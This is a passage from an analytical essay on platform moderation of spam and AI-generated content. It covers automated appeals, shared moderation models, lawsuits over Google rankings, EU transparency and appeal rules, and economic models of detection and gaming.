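Appeals correct mistakes only if the second decision can differ from the first for a good reason. Suppose a language model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every owner appeals. A careful person who recognises 70% of the mistakes would restore 700 posts. If the same model reviews the same posts under the same policy, it may repeat its decision in 95% of cases and restore only 50. The reversal rate would fall from 70% to 5%, making the platform look far more accurate even though it had made the same number of mistakes.

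Language models can also give different answers about the same post from one run to the next, so a platform that runs the model again may restore some posts by chance and leave identical ones down.

Automated appeals are more useful when the model receives new information, such as the owner's explanation, an animator's project files or evidence that two accounts belong to different people. A different model could also recognise some of the first one's mistakes. However, spammers can also write persuasive appeals, and generating them with a model costs almost nothing. A cautious platform could let software grant appeals immediately but require a person to approve refusals. Honest owners with obvious cases would get their accounts back in minutes, and reviewers would spend their time on the rest.

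Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against closed accounts, but some users doubt this. According to Notebookcheck's summary of New York Times reporting, Meta closed the accounts of Camille Hanson, an English teacher with nearly a million followers, for fraud in March 2026 without identifying a post. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her that no further review was possible. It is unclear from her description whether a person rejected the appeal. In Brazil, by contrast, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. Fast human review is therefore possible for a few important accounts, but offering it to everyone would cost much more.

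### The same model on many platforms

Small platforms can't afford to build their own moderation models. A free one like gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI tested with companies including Discord, could give them better enforcement than they have now. But if many of them adopt the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose five platforms each wrongly ban 2% of honest creators. If their errors are independent, almost 10% of creators lose at least one account, but only about three in a billion lose all five. If all five platforms use one model that makes the same errors everywhere, the total number of wrongful bans is the same, but the same 2% of creators lose all five accounts. Those creators have no other platform to move to, and can't point to other platforms' decisions as evidence that the first one was wrong.

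Real platforms would fall between these extremes. They write different policies, set different thresholds and see different information about an account. The disagreements in *Policy Over Purpose* suggest that using different models would further reduce the overlap in their errors, although models trained on similar data could still be biased against the same dialect. Platforms could measure the overlap by running each other's disputed cases through their own systems and counting how often they made the same mistake.

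A shared model is also easier to evade. Spammers can download gpt-oss-safeguard, guess at a platform's policy and rewrite a page thousands of times until it passes, without the platform seeing the failed attempts. A version that passes may work on every site that uses the model. YouTube creators could once test unlisted videos against its advertising software in much the same way, but they had to upload each one, so YouTube could see them doing it.

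## What platforms must explain, and who can appeal

A publisher who loses traffic or an account may want an explanation and a review by someone outside the company. US law does very little to guarantee either. The European Union has created several such rights since 2019, but most protect people who post on a platform, not the owners of websites that Google ranks lower.

### Three lawsuits over lost rankings

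Search King, an Oklahoma company, sold a service that was supposed to raise websites' Google rankings. It also ran an advertising network that set prices based on sites' PageRank scores, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*. In 2002 Google lowered Search King's score, and the company sued. In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the score, and it dismissed the case that May.

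The court held that a PageRank score was an opinion about a site's importance, "fundamentally subjective in nature", and that the First Amendment protected it. Nobody can prove that a site's true importance is 8 rather than 4. Since the opinion was lawful speech, Google could not be liable for the business Search King lost, even if it had lowered the score on purpose.

Search King's lawyer asked how Google could "invent" an opinion, since it had patented PageRank and presented it as objective. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* quotes this objection but argues that a ranking could still be an opinion, however Google had arrived at it. That seems right, because people chose what the formula would count. But it did not answer the company's other complaint, reported in Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Suit Against Google* (2003), that Google had "accused, judged and executed" it without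 notice, because free-speech protection does not depend on giving notice.

KinderStart, a directory for parents of young children, sued Google in 2006 after losing most of its traffic. It pointed to Google's website, which promised "no human involvement or manipulation of results". But in court, Google's lawyers described ranking as an editorial process in which the company was "exercising its judgment and expressing its opinion", according to BetaNews' *Google PageRank Lawsuit Dismissed a Second Time* (2007). The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but KinderStart still lost because it had to identify a provably false statement about its site, and a low score did not qualify. Its antitrust claims also failed, partly because the judge was not persuaded that a free search service was a market.

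The judge let KinderStart rewrite its complaint once, then dismissed the case in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (2007). In the same order, he denied Google's request to use a California law that lets defendants quickly defeat lawsuits aimed at their speech.

The third company, e-ventures Worldwide, got further. In 2014 Google told it that staff were removing 231 of its websites as "pure spam". E-ventures accused Google of unfair competition and of using removal to push it into buying ads. In 2016 a Florida court let the case proceed. Search Engine Land quotes Eric Goldman as saying that the court rejected "virtually all of Google's arguments". At that stage a US court must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, including, in this case, the claim that Google had acted in bad faith.

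Google won in February 2017, once the court could consider the evidence. *District Court Holds Google Search Results Protected by First Amendment*, by Google's law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the judge compared Google's choices with a newspaper editor's decisions about what belongs on the front page. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Has A First Amendment Right* quotes him as saying that the Constitution protects such decisions "whether they are fair or unfair".

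That reasoning means a court need not decide whether Google was right about the sites, and it gives companies little reason to explain themselves. In the judgment, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017), the court noted that Google had not publicly announced its reasons, and ruled that the removal itself was not a false statement. If Google had publicly accused a site of buying links, the owner could at least have tried to prove the accusation false.

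All three were trial-court decisions, which other courts do not have to follow. But their conclusions were similar, and Goldman found it hard to believe that anyone was still litigating the issue in 2017.

### A European duty to describe ranking

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires search engines to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. Search engines may withhold their algorithms and any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results.

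Google can meet this duty with a general account of relevance, quality and usability. The owners of HouseFresh could not have learned from such an account why their air-purifier reviews had fallen in search results.

The regulation gives more protection to businesses that sell through a marketplace or an app store. If the service restricts or suspends them, it must give reasons, and larger services must also offer a complaints system and name mediators. The owner of a website in search results gets none of these protections, but has one narrow right to see the complaint when Google has demoted or removed the site because a third party complained.

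Authorities also made little use of the law. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes it as dormant for most of its six years. That began to change in November 2025, when Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to revise its terms. Booking amended its own terms by a French deadline two months later.

By then the European Commission had proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, so the regulation remains in force for now. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, complicates repeal because it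 relies on the 2019 regulation to define a search engine.

### Who gets a statement of reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, limits payments or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the service applied, whether it used automation, and how the user can object.

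Users of all but the smallest online platforms then have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform may use software to help handle the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the decision. A user can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified.

Courts have sometimes enforced these rights. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the law by making a user's account harder to find without properly telling him why.

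A website that Google demotes in search almost certainly gets no statement of reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 17 covers services that store information at a user's request. YouTube stores videos that creators upload, whereas Google copies web pages into its search index on its own initiative. The law does not entirely settle the point, since it classifies services by how they work, and a lawyer could argue that a search engine is partly a host. Google evidently disagrees, because its *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits outside dispute settlement to certain "online platforms", and the EU classes Google Search separately, as a very large online search engine.

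| What happens in the EU | Explanation | Where to object |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube removes a video for breaking its rules | Statement of reasons | YouTube, then an outside dispute body |
| A social network demotes a post for breaking its rules | Statement of reasons | The platform, then an outside dispute body |
| A Google reviewer applies a manual action to a website | A notice in Google's tool for site owners | A reconsideration request to Google |
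| Google's ranking software places a website lower | Only the public description of ranking | No formal appeal |

The last row covers Panda, the helpful-content system and every core update, which between them probably cost honest publishers more than manual actions did.

The rules for social networks have a similar gap. Platforms must give a reason when they demote a post for breaking a rule, but not when their software merely predicts that people won't like it. A platform could therefore treat low quality as ordinary ranking and explain nothing. Spam has its own exemption, because Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content". This sensibly spares platforms from sending millions of explanations to a bot network. But the platform decides who belongs in that category, so an honest publisher mistaken for a spammer may not get the explanation it needs to show the mistake.

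### Forty-one statements a second

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 41 a second. Nobody could write that many individual explanations, and the platforms mostly filled in a form with standard categories and phrases.

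The study found that platforms only partly followed the database's structure and that a remarkable share of the records was inconsistent, with X's the worst. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) examined 156 million statements from a two-month period and found that platforms had used automation both to detect and to decide most cases, though X reported using none. TikTok recorded over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, a gap too large to be explained by better behavior among X's users.

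The most common reason in that sample was that content fell outside the "scope of the platform service". This can cover anything from an unsupported language to a product the site doesn't sell. A creator who received only that phrase would not know what to fix. *Automated Transparency* (2024), by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof, Goanta and colleagues, examined 131 million statements submitted in November 2023 and similarly found that the form left platforms a great deal of discretion over how much to reveal.

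All three studies cover the database's first months, and the Commission has since revised the form. The database still does not contain the posts, so researchers can count how often a platform gave "spam" as its reason but cannot check whether the posts were spam.

### What outside bodies overturn

Outside dispute bodies can look at the posts. They overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, whose figure is the broadest available. Individual bodies can report much higher rates. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that handles disputes with several large social networks, said in its first transparency report in September 2025 that it had overturned over three-quarters of roughly 1,500 decisions.

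Many of those were default decisions, which the centre made in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Suppose a body closes 100 cases, decides 50 by default and overturns 25 of the other 50. It will report an overturn rate of 75%, although it disagreed with the platform in only half of the cases it could examine. The defaults reflect the platform's cooperation rather than the accuracy of its decisions.

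A user who wins may also see no change, because the law does not make these decisions binding. Google says it will work with the bodies where the law requires but is not bound by their decisions. Platforms still have a financial reason to settle strong cases early, since they pay the body's fees when they lose, while users pay little or nothing.

Outside bodies hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes that users raise within the platforms, so they cannot correct many mistakes directly. They could do more good if platforms used each case to test the rule or classifier behind the decision and then reviewed similar cases.

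### Brussels and the site reputation rule

The EU has used competition law to intervene in search rankings. In November 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into Google's rule against sites renting out their reputation to third parties. Its monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites and other publishers when they carried content from commercial partners, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to rank sites on fair and non-discriminatory conditions and to give businesses fair access to its search engine.

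Publishers argued that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are an ordinary part of their income, and that a manual action could remove a whole section from search almost overnight. Google called the Commission's investigation misguided. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2026 Google offered changes, and the Commission invited comments on them.

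Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the outcome on August 28. Two days later, manual actions under the rule, including existing ones, stopped affecting results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). These penalties continue elsewhere. Within the area, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time a newspaper's casino pages compete with other casino pages without help from the newspaper's reputation.

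The change resembles Google's 2016 switch from punishing bad links to ignoring them. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, argues that the result may be much the same for a coupon section that ranked well only because of its host site. That result will probably take longer, and Google has given no timetable.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the change as a "repeal", according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The word overstates the change, because the rule survives and Google can still separate sections that break it. Regnier said the Commission would monitor the new approach, but did not say it had closed the case. The think tank ITIF, a critic of the change, regards it as a loss for searchers in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).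 Google agrees, and says its European users are "no less frustrated" by this kind of spam than anyone else.

Outsiders can now test that claim because the same page may be penalized in London but not in Dublin. A researcher could run identical English searches from both cities and have people rate the results without knowing which city they came from. Results also differ between countries for other reasons, so the comparison would ideally include searches saved before August 30. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) reports that Google had apparently never before varied a spam policy by the searcher's location.

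Google has also promised to answer appeals, called reconsideration requests, from sites in the area within a short time and to explain its reasoning in more detail. "Eligible" sites can then take a dispute to mediation, though Rijo notes that Google's post did not define who is eligible.

Google already had a mediation scheme for search, but its terms give some reason for caution. CEDR's *The Google Search Mediation Scheme* describes a free service with up to seven hours of a mediator's time. The scheme covers access to Google's index but not disputes about ranking, so Google would have to widen it or use another scheme for these cases. Google must consent to each mediation unless the law requires it to take part, and the mediator makes no decision. CEDR says 85% of mediations end in a settlement, but that figure cannot include the disputes Google declines to mediate.

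None of this helps a site that a core update has demoted, because it covers only manual actions.

### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some disclosure about synthetic content. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing or barely alters what the user put in. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Chatbot providers must generally ensure that users know they are not talking to a human.

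The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, gave generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. It delayed the main duties for high-risk AI systems longer, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes.

These duties fall on companies that make generators and on people who publish the results. Article 50 does not require a platform that only hosts the material to find it, label it or explain its ranking. The article also does not cover most content farming. A machine-written page about unclogging a sink, for example, is not a deepfake and hardly informs the public on a matter of public interest. Reliable marks could still help platforms enforce their own labeling rules with fewer mistakes, if publishers do not remove the marks.

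### Does disclosure help spammers?

Since Panda, Google and other platforms have defended secrecy by arguing that spammers would use whatever they learned. The strength of this argument depends on what the platform would disclose, because a published rule, a list of ranking signals, the reason for one penalty and an overall error rate are useful to different people.

Honest publishers need to know a platform's rules to follow them, but spammers can use the same information to stay just within them. Still, a secret rule cannot deter anyone, and it will surprise people who would gladly have complied.

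Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results show that a company can publish quite a detailed standard. Search Engine Roundtable reported in late 2011 that they had leaked again. Google published them in full in 2015 and has kept them public. Since January 2025, the guidelines have required raters to give the lowest score to pages whose main content is almost entirely copied or AI-generated, with little effort, originality or added value.

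Google probably wouldn't have left the guidelines up for over a decade if they had done serious harm. A content farm that reads them learns that it should put in more effort, which is expensive. But it can also fake the signs of effort, perhaps by inventing an expert author with a biography and a photograph. Publishing a standard is therefore safest when meeting it costs less than faking it convincingly.

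Platforms have the strongest case for secrecy when it comes to the signals they use and how much weight each one gets. If software demotes pages with more than six ads, a content farm that knows this can show six and avoid demotion. The accounts behind China's paid articles for AI assistants adapted similarly.

Even here, secrecy burdens honest owners more than it does large spammers. If a site has lost its ranking for one of 20 possible reasons, and each repair takes two months to show an effect, an owner with a single site who tries the repairs one at a time will need 21 months on average to find the right one. A farm with hundreds of similar sites can test all 20 at once and find the right one in two months. Secrecy works better against small spammers, who have no spare sites to experiment on.

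In May 2024, outsiders got an unusual look at Google's internal search documentation after about 2,500 pages had become public by accident. The pages described some 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store. Google confirmed that the documents were authentic but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information. The warning was fair, because the documents did not show how much weight each attribute carries, and an attribute's presence does not prove that Google uses it in ranking.

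Search consultants nevertheless noticed attributes for a site-wide authority score, for users' clicks and for data from the Chrome browser. Google's representatives had for years denied or played down using such signals. Some denials may have been technically accurate, for instance because they referred to another company's authority score. But secrecy had clearly protected Google's public statements from contradiction, as well as protecting its search results from spam.

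Nobody could trace an obvious wave of spam to the leak. This suggests that a list of signals without weights helps spammers less than Google's critics and engineers expected, although Google could have changed its systems before anyone exploited the documents. The leak provides little evidence about how dangerous it would be to publish the weights.

Explaining a single penalty usually reveals much less about how a platform detects violations than publishing a list of signals would. Google's messages about "unnatural links", for example, did not show how it had recognised them. More detailed explanations are riskier, because a spammer with a thousand accounts could compare them and work out the threshold for a penalty. The platform can reduce this risk by naming the rule and the offending item but not the score, and by giving fuller explanations only to publishers with an established identity.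 The exemption for high-volume deception addresses the same risk more crudely.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for error rates. A breakdown of missed violations could show spammers where enforcement is poor, but YouTube already publishes recall for its automated moderation because EU law requires it. Spammers could learn almost nothing useful from a false-positive rate. Google has never published one for Panda, Penguin or the helpful-content system, even though content farms could not have used it to work out which pages to change.

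## What the cases share, and what changes when content costs almost nothing to make

In the table, "best evidence" means the strongest sign that a measure changed what people saw or what publishers did.

| Case | Target | Tool | Best evidence of effect | Mistaken harm | Adaptation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Panda, 2011 | Content farms | Site-wide demotion | Four article sites lost 87–94% of their visibility | Specialist sites and blogs | Subdomains, deleted pages | Advice, but no scores |
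| Google search spam, 2012–16 | Bought links, disguised shops | Demotion, warning labels | Orders fell when one seller's results vanished; cause uncertain | Repaired sites waited up to two years | Shops moved to new addresses | Share of searches affected, until 2016 |
| Facebook, 2013–18 | Clickbait, begging for likes | Demotion | German newspapers posted about 30% more serious political news | Ordinary news publishers | Provocation to get comments | Criteria with examples |
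| YouTube advertising, from 2017 | Videos that advertisers avoid | Demonetisation | Fewer ads on conspiracy videos | Small channels waited longest | Test uploads | Icon and appeal |
| YouTube, 2020 | Rule-breaking videos | Removal by software | Removal counts only | Reversal rate doubled to 50% | Not measured | Removals and appeals |
| Google, 2022–26 | Pages made mainly to rank | Demotion, manual actions | Share of very poor result pages fell by a quarter | Independent review sites | Pages on respected hosts | A 45% reduction, without the method |
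| AI posts and videos, 2025–26 | Templates, unlabelled AI | Lost income or reach | None published | Complaints from off-camera creators | Too early to tell | Notices, but no error rates |
| Account closures, 2025 | Scams and abuse | Termination | Closure counts only | Wrongful bans, some lasting months | Not measured | Few reasons, no reversal counts |
| Music services, 2024–26 | Little-played or fully AI tracks | No royalties, deletion | AI still made up 43% of Tidal's deliveries | Musicians with small audiences | Not measured | Thresholds and tagged tracks |
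| Upload limits, 2023–26 | Sheer volume | Cap per account | arXiv's total rose in the first month | Prolific lone authors | Co-authors can submit | The limit itself |

Platforms mostly reported how much they had done and seldom whether users were better off. The main exceptions are YouTube's appeal figures, which showed that it made more mistakes in 2020, and the precision and recall figures that EU rules now require.

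Measures against whole sites or accounts tended to have the largest effects and to harm the most legitimate work. But site-wide scoring did not reliably demote the sites it was meant to, and eHow, an intended target, gained from the first version of Panda. Measures against single items can also be harsh. Spotify's minimum stream count hurt composers with many little-played tracks.

Penalties usually arrived faster than corrections. Google's 2016 version of Penguin and Meta's 2026 label rule narrowed the gap.

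Many targets of the crackdowns moved to something the rule did not measure, though some, like the German newspapers, adapted in ways the platform wanted. Demand Media mostly bought fewer articles, because the articles were no longer profitable. The responses differed largely because the cheapest way to comply varied from case to case.

### When it pays to fake

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change his features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes the change only if

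*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2

Jury wants to make the decision that is correct for Contestant's original features. For example, a school might admit children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents could then fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer predict much.

The remedy is to rely less on features that are easy to change. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. They assumed that a spammer could easily write a longer message but would lose income by removing a web address or phone number. A classifier that took these differences into account beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the rule only a little, but the gaming was simulated, and the researchers called the values they assigned to each change "rather arbitrary".

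Tang and colleagues used a feature of this kind in their study of paid articles written for AI assistants. The Chinese network could change its headlines within days, but every article had to name the client, so they followed those names from account to account.

Their data also show adaptation through new accounts, which the two-player game leaves out. Ranked lists became the network's main format in 2025, but among the 211 accounts that were busy in both 2024 and 2025, the typical account's share of lists rose only from 7% to 10% of promotional articles. Most of the shift came from accounts that first appeared in 2025. These accounts published half of that year's promotional articles, and 79% of the ones they published were lists. A platform that watches only how its known offenders respond to a new rule could therefore miss most of the response.

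These defences also burden honest publishers. Suppose a search engine scores pages from 0 to 100, and pages that deserve to rank score at least 50. If spammers can profitably fake up to 10 points, the engine can keep them out by raising the minimum score to 60. An honest page with 55 points then needs five more to rank, and its publisher might get them by adding an author biography that readers don't want.

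Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to people who deserve acceptance the social burden:

social burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | the person deserves acceptance]

Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best ordinary rule also increases this burden. The increase can fall hardest on people already at a disadvantage, which in publishing might mean small sites without staff to keep up with Google's advice. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden, which may mean tolerating some gaming.

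A platform can check claims as well as raise the bar. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs another 2. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If it catches 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. More frequent checks can therefore lead people to improve instead of cheat, even when the rule stays the same.

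### What a catch rate has to be

The same reasoning shows why cheap production matters so much. In an invented example, a spam page costs *c* to make and earns *R* if it escapes detection. If the platform catches a share *q* of such pages before they earn anything, the average profit is (1 − *q*)*R* − *c*. Spam stops paying when

*q* > 1 − *c*/*R*

Suppose a page earns *R* = $20 if the platform doesn't catch it. To eliminate the profit, the platform needs to catch a quarter of the pages if a freelancer writes each one for $15, but 99.95% if a language model writes each one for a cent. If a detector caught 95%, the freelancer's employer would lose an average of $14 a page, while the AI publisher would still make 99 cents.

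The platform can also close the publisher's account. If the account is worth *A*, and the publisher loses it whenever the platform catches a page, the break-even catch rate becomes

*q* = (*R* − *c*)/(*R* + *A*)

| What detection costs the publisher | Page costs $15 | Page costs $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The page's income | 25% | 99.95% |
| The page's income and a $1,000 account | 0.5% | 2% |
| The page's income and a $1 account | 24% | 95% |

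If a platform closes a $1,000 account whenever it catches a bad page, catching about one in 50 is enough to make such pages unprofitable, even when each costs only a cent to make. But each false positive also costs an honest user $1,000. If the platform wrongly flags one page from each of 1,000 honest users, closing their accounts costs them $1 million in total, while blocking only the pages would cost them $20,000.

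A more serious difficulty, shown in the bottom row, is that an account worth $1,000 to an honest creator may be worth almost nothing to a spammer who can open another. Many accounts in the Chinese network seem to have been disposable. Tang and colleagues found that 68% of its main Bilibili accounts had published a promotional article as their first post. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56% had posted no promotion in the 60 days before the data ended. Threatening to close such an account has little effect compared with making the same threat to a creator who has spent ten years building an audience.

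A platform can make new accounts more valuable by requiring proof of identity, a deposit or an endorsement like arXiv's, but each of these also makes it harder for honest newcomers to start. Fast detection also matters, because a farm that publishes 200 pages before the platform catches the first has already earned $4,000 and can afford to lose a $1,000 account.

Platforms can also deter the same spammer with different mixes of detection and punishment. In this example, catching 2% of pages and taking away an account worth $1,000 deters about as well as catching 20% and charging $80. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty allowed and very little detection, because detection costs money. A planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties.

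But more checking also produces more false accusations, so honest people lose about the same amount on average under both mixes of checking and penalties. The planner's choice depends on the assumption that harm rises faster than the penalty, so that taking $1,000 from one creator is worse than taking $100 from each of ten. That seems right for someone who relies on a channel to pay the rent. Closing accounts for a first serious offence, with little human review, is close to the company's preferred mix.

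The example is too simple in one important way, because it keeps *R* fixed at $20 however many pages people publish. In reality they compete for the same readers. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models the income from one item as proportional to

(audience for the topic / items on the topic)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, four times as many items on a topic means half the income for each. A page that earned $20 would then earn $10, and the publisher who pays $15 would stop. The publisher who pays a cent would still have $9.99 and every reason to continue. Competition could eventually reduce the spammer's profit to almost nothing, but by then it would have driven out most of the people whose work costs money.

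### Where the older cases still apply

The business has changed less than the technology. Demand Media chose its topics from what people searched for on Google, and the Chinese network writes its headlines to match what people ask an assistant. Half of the list headlines on its main Bilibili accounts in 2026 repeated the keyword of a likely question, and 63% promised a ranking of a given number of products. Tang and colleagues also found that 96% of the promotion for little-known clients was for ordinary goods and services. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies, so in this respect the network is more like a content farm than like those earlier spammers.

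Publishers still depend on a few companies for their audience, and those companies still have to choose between missing bad material and punishing good material. Base rates affect an AI-image detector in the same way as any other detector. The main lessons about procedure therefore apply fairly well to AI-generated content. Whether the disputed item is a page about sinks or an AI-assisted song, an honest person needs to know which rule the platform applied and to have a review that could reverse the decision.

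### When polished work stops meaning much

The older campaigns were easier because content took more effort to make. Zou and Xu argue that this effort gave platforms a free first round of selection, since few people were willing and able to make a video. Their own team once took five days to make a five-minute animated science video and now makes three to five in a day.

They also simulated a feed that promotes videos through three rounds of tests on viewers. At the start, 5% of new videos are good. When extra mediocre videos raise the number of new videos to as much as three times the original volume, almost everything in the top round is still good. At ten times the volume, only about 12% of it is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. If producers design the extra videos to do well in the tests, the share is only about 7% at three times the volume. The settings are invented, and changing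 them one at a time moved the point at which good videos became a minority to anywhere between three and 40 times the original volume. The simulation shows that such a feed can fail suddenly, but not how close any real platform is to failing.

Cheap production can also leave people worse off overall. In the model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), cheaper AI content lowers prices but makes good work harder to find. If crowding does enough harm, that loss outweighs the benefit of lower prices. How much harm crowding does in practice remains an empirical question.

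Evidence from research papers suggests that careful prose has already lost some of its value as a sign of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million papers posted on three sites between 2018 and mid-2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers apparently written without AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

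The study had to infer AI use from the wording of abstracts and could not show that AI caused the reversal. Its data end in mid-2024, and newer models are far more capable. Still, a classifier trained on older papers to treat complex prose as a sign of quality would have been less accurate on newer ones. Panda's raters also judged partly by appearance, which a model can now imitate for almost nothing.

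Cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, provide a cleaner test because the site recorded who used AI. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million applications there in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that wrote a letter to fit the job advertisement. Before then, workers whose letters closely matched the advertisement were more likely to hear back from the employer. Afterwards, this correlation fell by 52%, even for letters workers wrote without the tool.

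Employers relied more on workers' reputations instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, which may explain some of the change. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, so employers seem to have coped. But a shift towards reputation favours established workers over new ones. Search engines that can no longer judge a page by its prose may also rely more on the site's name, which would help magazines and hurt small specialists like HouseFresh.

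### Good AI work, and platforms that sell the tools

A content farm's low costs were a fairly good reason to suspect its articles, because $15 rarely paid for any research. AI weakens that inference because cheap content can now be excellent. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they began using AI, depending on the site. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom were probably writing in a second language. A rule against AI-assisted writing would especially disadvantage these researchers, whatever the quality of their science.

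Demoting everyone who optimises for the algorithm has a similar drawback. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models a contest between an AI search engine and publishers who rewrite their pages so that it will cite them. The engine can't distinguish rewrites that improve a page from those that only manipulate the ranking. Its best defence becomes weaker as higher-quality publishers manipulate more, because punishing manipulation then removes more good sources.

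The platforms' position has also changed, because several companies that now restrict AI content also supply the tools that generate it, whereas Google never sold Demand Media its articles. On Freelancer.com, the platform's own tool helped write 16.8% of all the cover letters in the study, which helped weaken a signal that its paying employers had used. Google had a conflict of interest too, since it earned advertising income from content farms while deciding how to rank them. But a company can stop placing ads on a site more easily than it can abandon a product it has built into its camera or editing software.

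### If nobody visits the page

Google's Panda update worked because content farms needed visitors from search. If an AI assistant answers a reader's question, the reader may never open a web page, and honest publishers and content farms would both lose advertising income. Demoting a site, or promising to restore its ranking, would then matter less to both.

Promotional articles can be worth publishing even if nobody reads them, because the client pays to be mentioned in an AI assistant's answers. In one of the tests by Tang and colleagues, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15% of other answers. This is only a correlation, but if the articles do cause the mentions, an assistant that stops citing them removes what the client is paying for, much as demotion removed a content farm's visitors.

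It is uncertain how far AI assistants will replace visits to publishers' sites. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models people choosing between an AI's summary and individual publishers, with three possible outcomes depending on the AI's reliability. In one, nobody chooses the AI, and publishers behave as if it did not exist. But the model assumes that AI will not replace publishers entirely, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

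Some evidence suggests that AI search sends readers to different sources as well as keeping them on the search page. Kusumegi and colleagues report that after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than the trend among Google users would have predicted. But the records omit people who were satisfied with the chatbot's answer and didn't click through.

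### When a disclosure rule pays

Requiring creators to declare their use of AI is one of the few tools that content farms did not face. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, January 2026) models when such a rule benefits a platform and compares it with having the platform's detector label AI content on its own.

Under the rule, a creator has three choices:

| Choice | Creator's payoff |
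|---|---|
| Make the item by hand | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and declare it | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |

The platform takes a share *r* of the income. Work made by hand has a quality of 1 and costs *c*, while AI work has a quality of *v* and costs *δc*. Viewers value labelled AI work at a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* varies between creators. The detector is right with probability *β*. If it detects hidden AI use, viewers reduce the value further, by a factor *k*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*.

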